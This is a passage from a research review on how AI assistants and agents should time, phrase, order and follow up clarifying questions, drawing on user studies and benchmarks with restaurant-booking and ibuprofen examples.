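About one answer in eight was wrong in the second group. People in that group answered roughly twice as many questions and more of them gave up, apparently because the wrong answers misdirected many searches. A question can therefore demand more of people than the time it takes to answer, if a wrong answer leads to further questions. The error rate varies a good deal, however. In a similar test with 21 crowd workers, *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (Zou, Chen and Kanoulas, 2020) found only 1.5% of answers wrong.

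Participants gave wrong answers almost as fast as right ones (medians of 5.1 and 4.7 seconds), but took longer to choose "not sure" (8.2 seconds). A slow reply may be a sign that the person doesn't know, but a quick reply can still be wrong.

These times are far below half a minute, but even five seconds would be too long for the question about a memo's font, because the expected value of the answer was only about three seconds.

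The reasons people gave for stopping provide a rough check on the previous section's assumption that 3% of people leave at each question. In the first group, 21% stopped because of fatigue or irrelevant questions, and searches averaged 11.4 questions, so about 0.21/11.4, or 1.8%, gave up at each question. The same calculation for the second group gives 0.56/21, or 2.7%. These estimates are loose because the reasons come from a questionnaire at the end of the study, while the averages come from individual searches.

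### Why eleven questions is not a budget for a chat

Zou and colleagues conclude that people are willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. But most of the first group stopped because they had found the product, so their average mainly measures how many questions the algorithm needed. A better algorithm would have lowered it even if people were just as patient. A few long searches, of up to 48 questions, also raised the average well above the median. About half of this group told the researchers they would be willing to answer six to ten questions.

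The setting also encouraged people to keep answering. The researchers recruited highly rated workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 to answer questions. The workers had no search box to use instead. They had just read the facts they needed, could reply with one of three fixed answers, and saw new products after every reply. A host who asks an assistant for a table for eight may not have decided on a price, has to type a reply, and could telephone the restaurant instead. The conference version, *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, acknowledges that the study simulated shopping and isolated the questions from everything else a shopper would normally do.

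The shopping experiment doesn't show how many questions people in a chat will tolerate, and none of this proves that they are less patient. They may tolerate more questions when the answer matters to them, and people welcomed questions in Google's Wayfinding study of health conversations.

### Good, middling and off-topic questions in web search

The quality of questions may matter more than their number. *Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, 2021) describes an experiment with 106 volunteers, all students or staff at two universities. They chose from five search tasks, such as finding the scientific name of Idaho's state flower, and bookmarked the pages they thought relevant. On most searches, a question appeared above the results with up to five possible answers, and clicking one ran a new search.

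Two experts had written the questions at three levels of quality. For the Idaho task, an off-topic question asked what the user wanted to know about the state flag. A middling question asked what they wanted to know about the state flower but didn't offer "scientific name" as an answer. The good question had the same wording and included that answer.

| | No question shown | Clicked an off-topic question | Clicked a middling question | Clicked a good question |
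|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bookmarks per results page | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| Seconds spent on the results page | 56 | 37 | 34 | 74 |

The gain from a good question is modest, about a third of a standard deviation. Satisfaction with the whole task rose by a similar amount, from an average rating of 2.88 without questions to 3.26 among people who clicked on a good one.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), the journal article that followed, calls both low- and mid-quality questions harmful. The table supports this for off-topic questions. The harm from mid-quality questions is hard to see, since people who clicked on them found as many correct pages as people who saw no question, and spent less time on the page.

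The table also covers only the people who clicked. Someone who clicks on an answer about the state flag gets results about the flag, so they find little about the flower. Most people avoided this mistake, clicking on 62% of the good questions they saw, 17% of the middling ones and 11% of the off-topic ones. People who saw questions during a task but clicked on none gave average ratings of about 2.7, slightly below the 2.88 without questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unwanted questions seem to have done them little harm.

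Repeated questions had a clearer effect. People clicked on 40% of the questions at their first search and 11% at their fourth. Some of this fall may reflect who was still searching, since people who need a fourth search are those whose task is going badly. But earlier poor questions also seem to have put people off later good ones. People clicked on 74% of good questions when they had seen only good ones, 50% when an off-topic question had come first, and 47% when a middling one had. These click rates are the experiment's closest measure of lost confidence, and they were about as low after a middling question as after an off-topic one.

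### A poor question followed by a good one

An assistant will sometimes ask a bad question, so it matters whether a better one can make up for it. Zou, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Asking Clarifying Questions* with 89 paid participants and 241 search sessions. Some participants saw no questions, and the others saw questions whose quality followed a randomly assigned order. For a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a poor question was about Bellevue Hospital in New York, a middling one was whether the user meant Bellevue, Nebraska, and a good one was which of five Bellevues the user meant.

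| Questions shown in the session | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| A poor one, later another poor one | 2.97 |
| A poor one, later a good one | 3.04 |
| A good one, later a poor one | 3.28 |
| A good one, later another good one | 3.33 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 |

The researchers conclude that a good follow-up question reduces the damage from a poor one. Satisfaction recovered 0.07 of the 0.36 points lost, or about a fifth. That is too small to rely on, and the paper marks none of the differences from the group without questions as significant. The rows also share sessions, because a session with a poor question, then a good one, then another poor one counts in several rows.

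The click data are more encouraging. In sessions that began with a poor question, people clicked on 12% of later poor questions and 61% of later good ones, so they were evidently still reading the questions and could tell which were useful. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which people also kept clicking on good questions after a bad one, but less often.

Middling questions again did not visibly reduce satisfaction when they appeared alone. Together, the two experiments provide fairly good evidence that useful questions help and off-topic ones hurt, but weak evidence that middling ones leave people worse off than no question at all.

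In the second experiment, people found 1.7 correct pages per minute without questions, between 1.2 and 1.4 when a question appeared at every search, and 2.0 when a question appeared only if it was good. This suggests that an assistant that asks only good questions can save people time, even after they have read and answered them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who saw questions at every search ran over twice as many searches per session as people who saw none, and it's not clear how many of those searches the questions caused.

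### Clicks on questions in Bing

Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied the same kind of question in real use. They analysed 74.6 million cases in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed a question and two to five clickable answers between the search box and the results. They give click rates only relative to the average, so we can't tell what share of people answered. Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues (2024), in *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification*, report that only about 17% of the query-question pairs in a public collection of Bing data received any engagement. This is a share of pairs rather than people, but it means that most of the questions went unused however often Bing showed them.

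People who had typed a full question were more willing to answer a clarifying question. Their click rate was 1.58 times the average, compared with 0.96 times for other queries. Longer queries also drew more clicks. This is some reason to expect people to be more patient in a chat, where they write in sentences, but the higher click rates could equally reflect harder searches.

People clicked on the question about twice as often when the query had one subject with several aspects (1.52 times the average) as when it had several possible meanings (0.70 times). Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top results usually fit the most common meaning of an ambiguous query, so most people find what they want and skip the question.

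Signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a result quickly or rewording the query, were 16.6% less common in sessions where people used the question than in Bing as a whole. This is weak evidence that the questions helped, because Bing asks only about some queries and the people who clicked chose to. The researchers also warn that the comparison is not fully representative.

### Warnings that people learn to ignore

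Doctors face a harsher version of this problem. Hospital prescribing software interrupts them with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses, most of which they override. They are often right to, for example when the warning is about two medicines the patient has taken together for years without trouble. But a doctor who dismisses warnings all day may dismiss an important one by habit, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue.

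An assistant with low precision could create the same habit. If it asks every ibuprofen user about other medicines, nearly all will have nothing relevant to report. A person who answers such questions every day may start typing "no" without reading them. The drop in clicks on good questions after poor ones is consistent with this.

The comparison has limits, though. A doctor may see similar warnings dozens of times in a shift, whereas most people ask about ibuprofen only occasionally. A doctor who overrides a warning can still rely on the patient's record and their own judgement, but an assistant whose question is ignored has to continue without the detail or stop. Override rates also include sound decisions as well as careless ones, so they don't measure error. High override rates are a good reason to avoid needless questions, but they don't show how many an assistant can ask before people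 stop reading.

### How the form of a question changes its burden

Ready-made answers save users typing, and offering a few more seems to add little effort. In the Bing data, the click rate was 0.95 times the average with two answers and 1.03 to 1.05 times the average with three to five. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger difference in human ratings of Bing's questions. In one of its two datasets, raters called 65% of the questions with two answers good, compared with 75% with three and about 84% with four or five.

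A list of suggested answers may leave out the one a person needs. That was the only difference between the middling Idaho question and the good one. An open question avoids this problem, but the person must then work out what to write. A sensible compromise is to offer a few likely answers and allow for others, as in "7, 7.30, 8, or another time?"

The evidence on wording is less consistent. On Bing, click rates for different templates differed by as much as 500%, with "What are you trying to do?" far ahead of "Which … do you mean?" Across the two datasets in Rahmani and colleagues' study, raters scored the second wording higher, possibly because each wording appears with different queries, so the figures partly reflect the searches rather than the wording. A developer who tuned questions only for clicks could end up with questions that attract users but don't help them.

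Whether to ask several questions at once depends on how much each interruption costs. Suppose an assistant has n questions that take a seconds each to answer, and the person needs s seconds to return to the conversation each time. Sending them all in one message costs na + s. If the assistant asks one at a time, earlier answers may make some questions unnecessary, so that it asks only m of them, at a cost of m(a + s). The costs are equal when

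s = (n − m) × a / (m − 1).

Suppose an assistant has four questions that each take five seconds to answer, and only two will turn out to be needed. Asking them one at a time saves the person ten seconds of answering, but they have to return to the chat for the second question. Someone already waiting in the chat can return in less than ten seconds, so asking one at a time takes less of their time. Someone who has left an agent to work alone will usually take longer to return, so it is better to send all the questions in one message, especially if the task stops until each reply arrives.

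A question is easier to ignore when it comes with a provisional answer. The Bing panes appeared on a page that already had search results, so anyone who didn't want to answer could read on. For the dinner, an assistant could make a cancellable reservation for half past seven and ask whether another time would be better, so that the host has a table even if they never reply.

The same arrangement is riskier when failing to get the missing information could cause harm. Bing users often skipped the question when the results already fitted the most likely meaning of their query. Someone taking ibuprofen may likewise stop reading after seeing the adult limit and miss the question about other medicines. The assistant should therefore put the warning about naproxen and aspirin next to the limit, or ask the question first.

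The form of a question also affects how much people have to disclose. Someone who takes no medicines loses nothing by saying so, but someone else may have to reveal a condition they have told nobody about. An average over all users would hide this difference. An assistant could ask for less by listing the medicines and conditions that make ibuprofen unsuitable, including pregnancy, and asking whether any of them applies. If the person says yes, the assistant can withhold the standard limit and refer them to a pharmacist without asking which one applies.

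## When people decline, cannot answer or stop replying

The rule for a single question includes r, the chance that asking brings a usable answer. Asking can fail in four ways. The ibuprofen user may decline to discuss her other medicines. She may not know whether her tablets are 200 mg or 400 mg because she threw the box away. She may give a vague or mistaken answer, such as "a couple earlier" when the assistant asks how many she has taken today. Or she may not reply.

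If an answer is vague, the assistant should usually ask one narrower question. Someone who doesn't know may be able to find out, or to answer an easier question. If someone refuses to answer, the assistant still lacks the detail and won't get it from them. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because the person may be annoyed, busy or content with what they already have.

### Silence and refusal in daily check-ins

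PITCH, a chatbot that acts as a productivity coach, provides field evidence on silence. For 14 weekdays in October 2024, it asked 12 graduate students about their plans each morning and their progress each evening. Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026), in *Having Lunch Now*, analysed all 336 conversations. In 109 of them (32%), the student left the chatbot's last message unanswered. The researchers also labelled what students did at each turn:

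| What the student did | Average share of turns |
|---|---|
| Ignored a message that was clearly not a closing one | 24.0% |
| Skipped a question or answered beside the point | 5.1% |
| Answered a question from several messages earlier | 3.0% |
| Refused or disagreed | 2.5% |

Silence was about ten times as common as refusal, although 11 of the 12 students refused at least once. A developer who counted only explicit refusals would miss most non-answers.

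Students abandoned the conversation at about 6% of PITCH's 1,758 messages, twice the 3% assumed in the calculation of question value. The comparison is rough because PITCH started the conversations itself and many of its messages were suggestions, whereas someone who has asked an assistant for help has more reason to reply.

The chatbot probably caused some of the silence, because it sometimes replied so quickly that it changed the subject before a student had finished answering. Silence also wasn't always final. Five students sent PITCH updates unprompted, in one case an hour after the morning conversation had ended.

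Students gave some context in 39% of their refusals. One turned down a suggested hiking snack because she was fasting. PITCH often acknowledged such reasons but kept pursuing its goal. For example, it told a student who felt ill to schedule distraction-free work for later. Refusals made up 3.7% of turns with a version that pursued a specific goal in each conversation, compared with 1.2% for a version with a general goal. These students were refusing advice, but an assistant can also learn from the reasons people give when they decline to provide a fact. If a host says "I can't give you a time because two guests are still checking their trains," the assistant can tell that it would be worth asking again once the guests have checked.

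### Questions that people cannot answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions software users could be expected to answer. They removed information from 500 reports of software problems and had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about what was missing. GPT-5 then counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not.

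Answerable questions tended to ask for things users could see, copy or do. A user can share an error message or say which version of Python is installed, but probably can't say which version would be best. It is more reasonable to ask for a ten-line script that reproduces the fault than for a description of the whole system. Each of these features only slightly distinguished answerable questions from the others, so they are more useful as guidance for writing questions than for filtering them.

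As models asked more questions, a smaller share of the questions could be answered, and the share of tasks solved levelled off. The researchers then trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions, and tested it on 250 tasks. A programming agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with CLARITI's questions, which averaged 3.0 per task, and 35.6% with GPT-5's, which averaged 5.1. It solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI's advantage came from what it asked about. 26% of CLARITI's questions were about what had gone wrong, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, and this kind of information was the most closely associated with success.

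When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. They may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to account for the whole drop. The 37% also doesn't measure what real users know, since a person may know which operating system they use without having written it in the report.

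Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, point out that people can usually say what they want but may not know a fact. They recommend questions whose answers are easy to recall, such as "Did you earn more than $X?" instead of a request for the exact figure. They did not test this advice. Their task, PACQ (pragmatic asking of clarifying questions), measures how much the answer to a question improves a later result. A program answered every question with a sentence from a fixed list, so answering required no recall and "I don't know" was not a possible reply.

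The advice makes sense when the decision depends on a threshold. A user who can't say when she last took ibuprofen may still know whether it was in the last four hours, which is enough to tell whether the minimum gap between doses has passed. If 60% of users could give the time and 95% could answer yes or no, the yes-or-no question would settle the decision about 1.6 times as often. But the threshold has to be the right one. Asking a host whether the spending limit is over £50 a head helps little if the limit is £30.

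### Asking again after a poor answer

An assistant should usually follow up a vague reply but accept a refusal. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this distinction. It used 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and a simulated user replied in six ways: precisely, vaguely, off topic, with a contradiction, with a factual error, or with a refusal. The model then had to answer or ask again. The benchmark counts it as correct to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and to ask again after the other four.

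In this table, d′ measures how well a model distinguishes vague replies from refusals. It comes from the two rates beside it.

| Model | Asks again after a vague reply | Asks again after a refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 85.5% | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 64.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 59.3% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 27.1% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ClarifyAgent | 85.8% | 16.1% | 2.1 |

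Of the ten models tested, all now old, Qwen2.5-7B accepted refusals most often, mainly because it seldom asked again after any reply. ClarifyAgent, the researchers' own procedure, has the same model list what is known, guess which of six kinds of user it has, and then decide what to do. This made the model better at telling the replies apart and also changed its threshold for asking again. But the test favours ClarifyAgent, because the researchers built the six kinds of user into the procedure.

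The benchmark's rule that a model should always answer after a refusal is too simple. It counts users as refusing whether they decline to explain or tell the assistant to go ahead. If the request is about dinner, answering is usually right in either case. But if someone asks for a child's dose of medicine and won't give the child's age, giving a number would be wrong.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested agents with other kinds of difficult user. Their simulated users requested services that didn't exist, went off topic, became impatient and angry, or sent fragments such as "Book train, 2". On restaurant, hotel and transport bookings, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 63% of the time with cooperative users, 49% with those who sent fragments and 48% with impatient ones. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate dropped much less, from 93% with cooperative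 users to 88% with those who sent fragments and 91% with impatient ones. Agents invented inputs for the booking tools more often when users sent fragments. They also apologised more to impatient users, and the apologies used up some of the 30 steps they had for the task.

These users always supplied every necessary fact eventually, and the researchers reran any conversation in which one was missing. The results therefore measure the harm done by delay and confusion, but not by a real refusal.

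### Learning to ask before the user stops

Researchers at MIT and Dartmouth trained an assistant for users who may stop answering at any point. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the assistant writes a description from which another model will generate a picture. The researchers split each detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 details and hid between one and 15 of them, choosing important ones more often. One request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign but not the horse and buggy on it. A simulated user who knows the full description answers the assistant's questions. The score is the share of hidden details that appear in the assistant's final description.

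One simulated user answers every question. The other answers p questions and then stops, where

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5.

B is the largest number of questions the assistant may ask, and b is any number from 1 to B. If B is ten, 3% of users stop after one answer, 35% stop after five or fewer, and 15% answer all ten. Users answer 6.5 questions on average. The formula makes users more likely to quit as the conversation continues. Of those who answer a fifth question, 13% stop there, compared with 3% under the constant rate assumed earlier. The researchers chose the exponent by judgement, not from data on real users.

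Researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one with patient users and the other with impatient ones. Each copy held 32 conversations about each request, and training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the conversations that recovered more hidden details than average. In the table, the first-column figures for impatient users come from subtracting the reported gains.

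| Test | Before training | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

The first row shows that training did little to improve the model's ability to guess hidden details. Nearly all the improvement came from its questions. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail.

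The trained models also asked questions that were 22 to 37 words longer on average. They usually asked about a topic, such as the background, rather than a specific property. The simulated user was instructed to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to the patient-trained model contained two or more hidden details. It revealed only 1% of the details without being asked a relevant question, so the gain did not come simply from a talkative user, but part of it came from broad questions that the user answered more fully than instructed.

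### Why training with impatient users did not help

The copy trained with impatient users did slightly worse with them than the copy trained with patient users did. The researchers had expected training with impatient users to teach the copy to ask its most valuable questions first.

Two features of the training probably explain this. The reward counted every hidden detail equally, so the model had little reason to ask about important details before minor ones. The stopping point was also random, so a tedious question was no more likely to end the conversation than a good one, and the model could not learn to keep users replying.

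Shim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their impatient users get angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, so an agent can learn to avoid provoking them. Training a small model on conversations with all four kinds of difficult user, instead of only cooperative users, raised its success rate with impatient users from 85% to 90% and its average across all users from 79% to 87%.

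### What 76 people did

The MIT and Dartmouth researchers then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan beforehand. Seventy-six people each tried to recreate six photographs, three with the untrained model and three with the copy trained with patient users. For each photograph, they wrote a request and answered up to 15 questions, but could stop at any time and have the picture made.

| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
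|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 533.7 seconds | 439.9 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions with the trained model and got closer to the photograph. But each exchange was longer, at about 95 words compared with 40. After adjustment for differences between pictures and in the number of answers, the questions were 20.9 words longer and the answers 16.8 words longer. Some of the time saved was probably waiting time, because the trained model generated less than half as much text, most of it hidden reasoning.

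The researchers didn't ask people why they stopped sooner, so the reason is unclear. They suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, which the patience formula doesn't account for. Longer questions could also have tired people, but the better pictures make the first explanation more plausible.

The trained model asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open ones, such as "What should be included in the background?" This seems to contradict Toles and colleagues' advice to ask for less. The difference is probably that the participants had the photograph in front of them. A broad question works when people can see the answer, but someone who has to remember how much ibuprofen they took yesterday will find a narrow one easier.

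### A budget for patience

In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), the user's patience depends partly on what the agent does. The user starts with a standard budget of ten points. A question uses two points, a proposal that the user rejects uses four, and a garbled message uses one. Looking things up uses none. If too few points remain for the next question, the agent must give a final answer with what it knows.

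Suppose an agent asks for the town and the hour of the dinner, then proposes a restaurant that is too expensive. The host rejects it, and the agent has two points left. It uses both to ask about the price limit, so it has to make its final booking without knowing about the nut allergy. If it had asked about the price before proposing anything, it would have had enough points left to ask about allergies too.

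With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model, simply adding the ability to ask raised success from 50% to 68% on retail tasks and from 47% to 55% on airline tasks, where the agent changes customers' records. On a shopping test, success rose only from 53% to 55%. On the same test, one questioning method uncovered 14% of the hidden requirements and succeeded 46% of the time, worse than never asking. Another uncovered 48% but left users with the least patience of any method and did no better than never asking.

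The penalties of two and four points are assumptions. The researchers also analysed 16,596 real sessions with a commercial agent. Among the sessions where two model judges agreed, 24% involved some misunderstanding of what the user wanted. This supports their concern about miscommunication, but it doesn't show how much patience a question uses up.

### Ask the most valuable question first

There is indirect evidence for asking the most valuable question first. In the picture study, people answered a median of three questions, so a fourth would have gone unanswered in at least half of the rounds. In the simulations, impatient users answered about two-thirds of the patient-trained model's questions, but those answers brought 86% of the improvement over not asking. The evidence is indirect because none of these experiments put the same questions in different orders.

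A short calculation shows when the order matters. Suppose an assistant has two questions. An answer to question 1 is worth v₁, and the person answers it with probability s₁. Otherwise they stop answering, but still get a result based on what they have said so far. Asking question 1 first has an expected value of

s₁v₁ + s₁s₂v₂,

and asking question 2 first has an expected value of s₂v₂ + s₁s₂v₁. Question 1 should go first if

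v₁ × s₁/(1 − s₁) > v₂ × s₂/(1 − s₂).

If two questions are equally likely to make the person stop replying, the assistant should ask the more valuable one first. A question that is more likely to make them stop has to be worth more to go first. The assistant can compare the two by multiplying each question's value by the odds that the person answers it rather than stops. Suppose learning about other medicines is worth ten minutes, learning the tablet strength is worth one, and 2% of people stop at the strength question. If 10% stop at the medicines question, it scores 90 and the strength question scores 49, so the assistant should ask about medicines first. If 20% stop there, the medicines score falls to 40, and strength should come first. Making the medicines question easier to answer, for example by naming naproxen and aspirin, would help keep it first.

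The order of the questions may also depend on the answers. Asking a host about seating is pointless before learning the town, because the town limits which restaurants are possible.

### What to do after a refusal

After a refusal, the assistant has to choose an action that is acceptable without the missing detail.

| Response | Dinner for eight | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Do not ask again | The host won't choose a kind of food, so the assistant picks one | The user won't discuss other medicines, so the assistant drops the question but keeps the warning |
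| State the assumption | "I have assumed half past seven" gives the host something to correct | "Assuming you take nothing else" is weak, because the user may not know which medicines matter |
| Cover both cases | Works for a list of restaurants but not for a booking | Works for tablet strength, since the assistant can give both limits |
| Choose the safer default | With no price limit, a modest restaurant with free cancellation | With the strength unknown, the limit for 400 mg tablets, which keeps an adult within the daily maximum for either strength |
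| Stop | Without a town, there is nothing to book | Without a child's age, the assistant gives no dose |

No single response suits every refusal. "You choose" gives the assistant permission to use its judgement, and asking again would ignore that. "I'd rather not say" gives no such permission. It can also be a sign that the default assumption is wrong. Suppose 2% of ibuprofen users take an interacting medicine, and that 20% of them decline the question, compared with 2% of everyone else. Someone who declines then has a 17% chance of taking such a medicine:

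0.02 × 0.20 / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.17.

These figures are illustrative, but whenever people with something to disclose are more likely than others to refuse to answer, using the usual default is riskier after a refusal than before the question. After a refusal, the assistant should therefore give the usual warnings and suggest asking a pharmacist, instead of telling the user that the standard limit applies. Patients also leave out relevant facts without refusing to answer, which the section on medical facts covers.

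When someone says they don't know, the assistant can help them find out. If the host doesn't know whether any guest has an allergy, for example, the assistant can offer to draft a message to the guests. A brush-off such as "I don't remember exactly", which the inattentive simulated users in the REVOIR tests gave, may justify one easier question, but repeating the original question is unlikely to help.

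An assistant should not treat silence as consent. If the host doesn't answer "May I pay the £80 deposit?", the assistant can hold a free reservation elsewhere, but it shouldn't pay. It should leave the question open, since the host may be in a meeting.

### Restaurants and clinics

Sometimes the assistant questions a third party, such as a restaurant manager or a clinic receptionist, who did not ask for its help and owes it no answer. The host has a reason to put up with questions because they gain from a good booking, but a manager on a busy Friday may have little reason to stay on the phone. None of these experiments included third parties, so their results are a poor guide to how many questions a manager would answer.

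A wrong booking hurts the host, but the questions take up the restaurant's time. An assistant that considers only its user's time will ask the manager too many questions. The assistant should look up the opening hours and menu before calling, then first ask whether there is a table for eight at half past seven on Friday. If there isn't, it has no reason to ask anything else about that time. Otherwise, it should ask about the nut allergy before asking about seating.

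A third party may also be right to refuse. A clinic receptionist usually shouldn't tell a caller what medicines a patient takes, even if the caller is an assistant acting for that patient. The assistant should then go back to the user, who can ask the clinic directly or read the label. Asking can also reveal private information. A call to a clinic, for example, may reveal that the user is a patient there. Some questions don't require a name, such as whether a dish is safe for a guest with a nut allergy.

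If a restaurant doesn't reply to a booking request, the assistant should tell the host that there is no booking. It can try another restaurant, which is often easier than getting the first one to answer. A clinic that holds the only record of a prescription may have no substitute, so if it doesn't reply, the assistant should treat the medicine as unknown.

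## Bookings, schedules and longer tasks: looking up, asking early or asking later

An assistant that can only talk must ask for a missing detail or guess it. An agent with access to the user's calendar, past messages and a booking tool can also look up some details and delay a question until it knows whether the answer matters. Even a short request like "book dinner for eight on Friday" calls for several of these approaches.

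| Missing detail | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's date, name for the reservation | Look it up | The calendar and the host's account contain them |
| Whether "eight" means people or o'clock | Look it up | A message inviting seven guests settles it |
| Town | Infer it and say so | The host's last six dinners were in Leeds |
| Nut allergy | Search the messages, then ask before starting | It rules out restaurants, and the messages may not mention it |
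| Hour | Hold a table for half past seven and allow correction | Changing a free reservation is easy |
| Price limit, kind of food | Ask midway, by showing two restaurants with free tables | The host may not know what they would accept until they see what is available |
| Deposit | Ask midway, if the restaurant wants one | Many restaurants don't, and the agent needs permission to pay |

### Looking up and inferring

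Searching first takes none of the host's time, and the host may not remember the answer anyway. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of personal agents' memory, the simulated users know roughly what is in their files, calendar and mail, and where to find it. If the agent asks for exact wording that they haven't been given, they say they don't remember and tell it to look. This seems realistic, and it suggests that "Where would I find the guest list?" is sometimes a better question than "Who is coming?"

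A search that finds nothing may not settle the matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that at least one guest has a nut allergy, and the host's messages would mention such an allergy half the time. If the agent searches and finds no mention, the chance is still

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%.

The search has roughly halved the risk, but the agent should still ask. The host may not know either, in which case the agent should ask the guests. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) simulates this kind of planning in a group chat, where each traveller has hidden preferences and the agent keeps a separate record of what it believes about each person.

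Inferring a detail is less certain than looking it up. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) tests whether agents can work out a traveller's preferences from past behaviour instead of asking. But the past behaviour may come from a different kind of occasion. If a host has booked six dinners in Leeds, all for two people, those bookings are good evidence of which town to book in but weak evidence of what the host would spend on a dinner for eight. The agent should therefore tell the host what it has inferred.

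### A held table and a prepaid one

How sure the agent must be to act without asking depends on whether it can undo a mistake. Suppose it is 90% sure that the host wants Leeds, and a question would take half a minute and bring a usable answer 95% of the time. If the restaurant allows free cancellation and a wrong booking takes two minutes to put right, asking would save an average of only 0.10 × 0.95 × 2, or about 0.2 minutes. That is less than the time the question takes, so the agent should book and tell the host it has done so. If the restaurant keeps an £80 deposit and the host values an hour at £20, a mistake is equivalent to losing 240 minutes, and asking would save about 23 minutes on average. By the same ask-or-act rule, the agent can skip the question if it is at least 74% sure of the town when cancellation is free, but it would have to be 99.8% sure when the deposit is at stake.

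If the host can cancel a free hold until noon on Thursday, the agent can also wait until then to ask about the hour. But other actions can make the booking harder to change long before that deadline. Once the agent has sent the time to seven guests, correcting it means writing to all of them again, so the agent should settle the hour before sending the invitations. Holds also tie up the restaurant's tables, and an agent that reserves five tables in order to cancel four is making other people bear the burden of its uncertainty.

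Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the same idea as a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If six of ten actions depended on the town, learning the right town now is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. The formula gives every action equal weight, which doesn't suit bookings. An agent can repeat six searches in seconds, but it can't recover one lost deposit.

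### How the value of an answer falls during a task

To measure this decline, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from the collection that Pu and colleagues had made by deleting details from complete instructions. Of these, 36 were short tasks that used software tools, 30 were office tasks on a simulated company's systems, and 18 were code repairs. The missing detail was a goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context.

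The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers sent the missing detail partway through as an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model usually took with complete instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with complete instructions, and again without ever supplying the detail. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

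| Task and missing detail | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tools, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Tools, constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Code, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

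The tool tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came at the first or second action. That column effectively shows the results of asking at the start.

The researchers conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a task, while an answer about an input stays useful until about halfway. The results on the tool tasks support the first claim: learning the goal 10% of the way through raised success by 38 percentage points over never learning it, while learning it at 30% raised success by only 10. But the gain from learning an input fell by a similar proportion, from 13 points to 3, so the contrast between the two kinds of detail is weaker than the researchers suggest.

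According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint also leaves agents worse off than never asking. The table shows this in a few cells, most clearly for inputs supplied 90% of the way through the tool tasks, where success was eight points lower, or about two cases out of 28. On code repairs, an answer at 90% still raised success by 12 to 25 points. One likely explanation is that an agent can rewrite code after a late correction, whereas a short tool task is nearly over by then.

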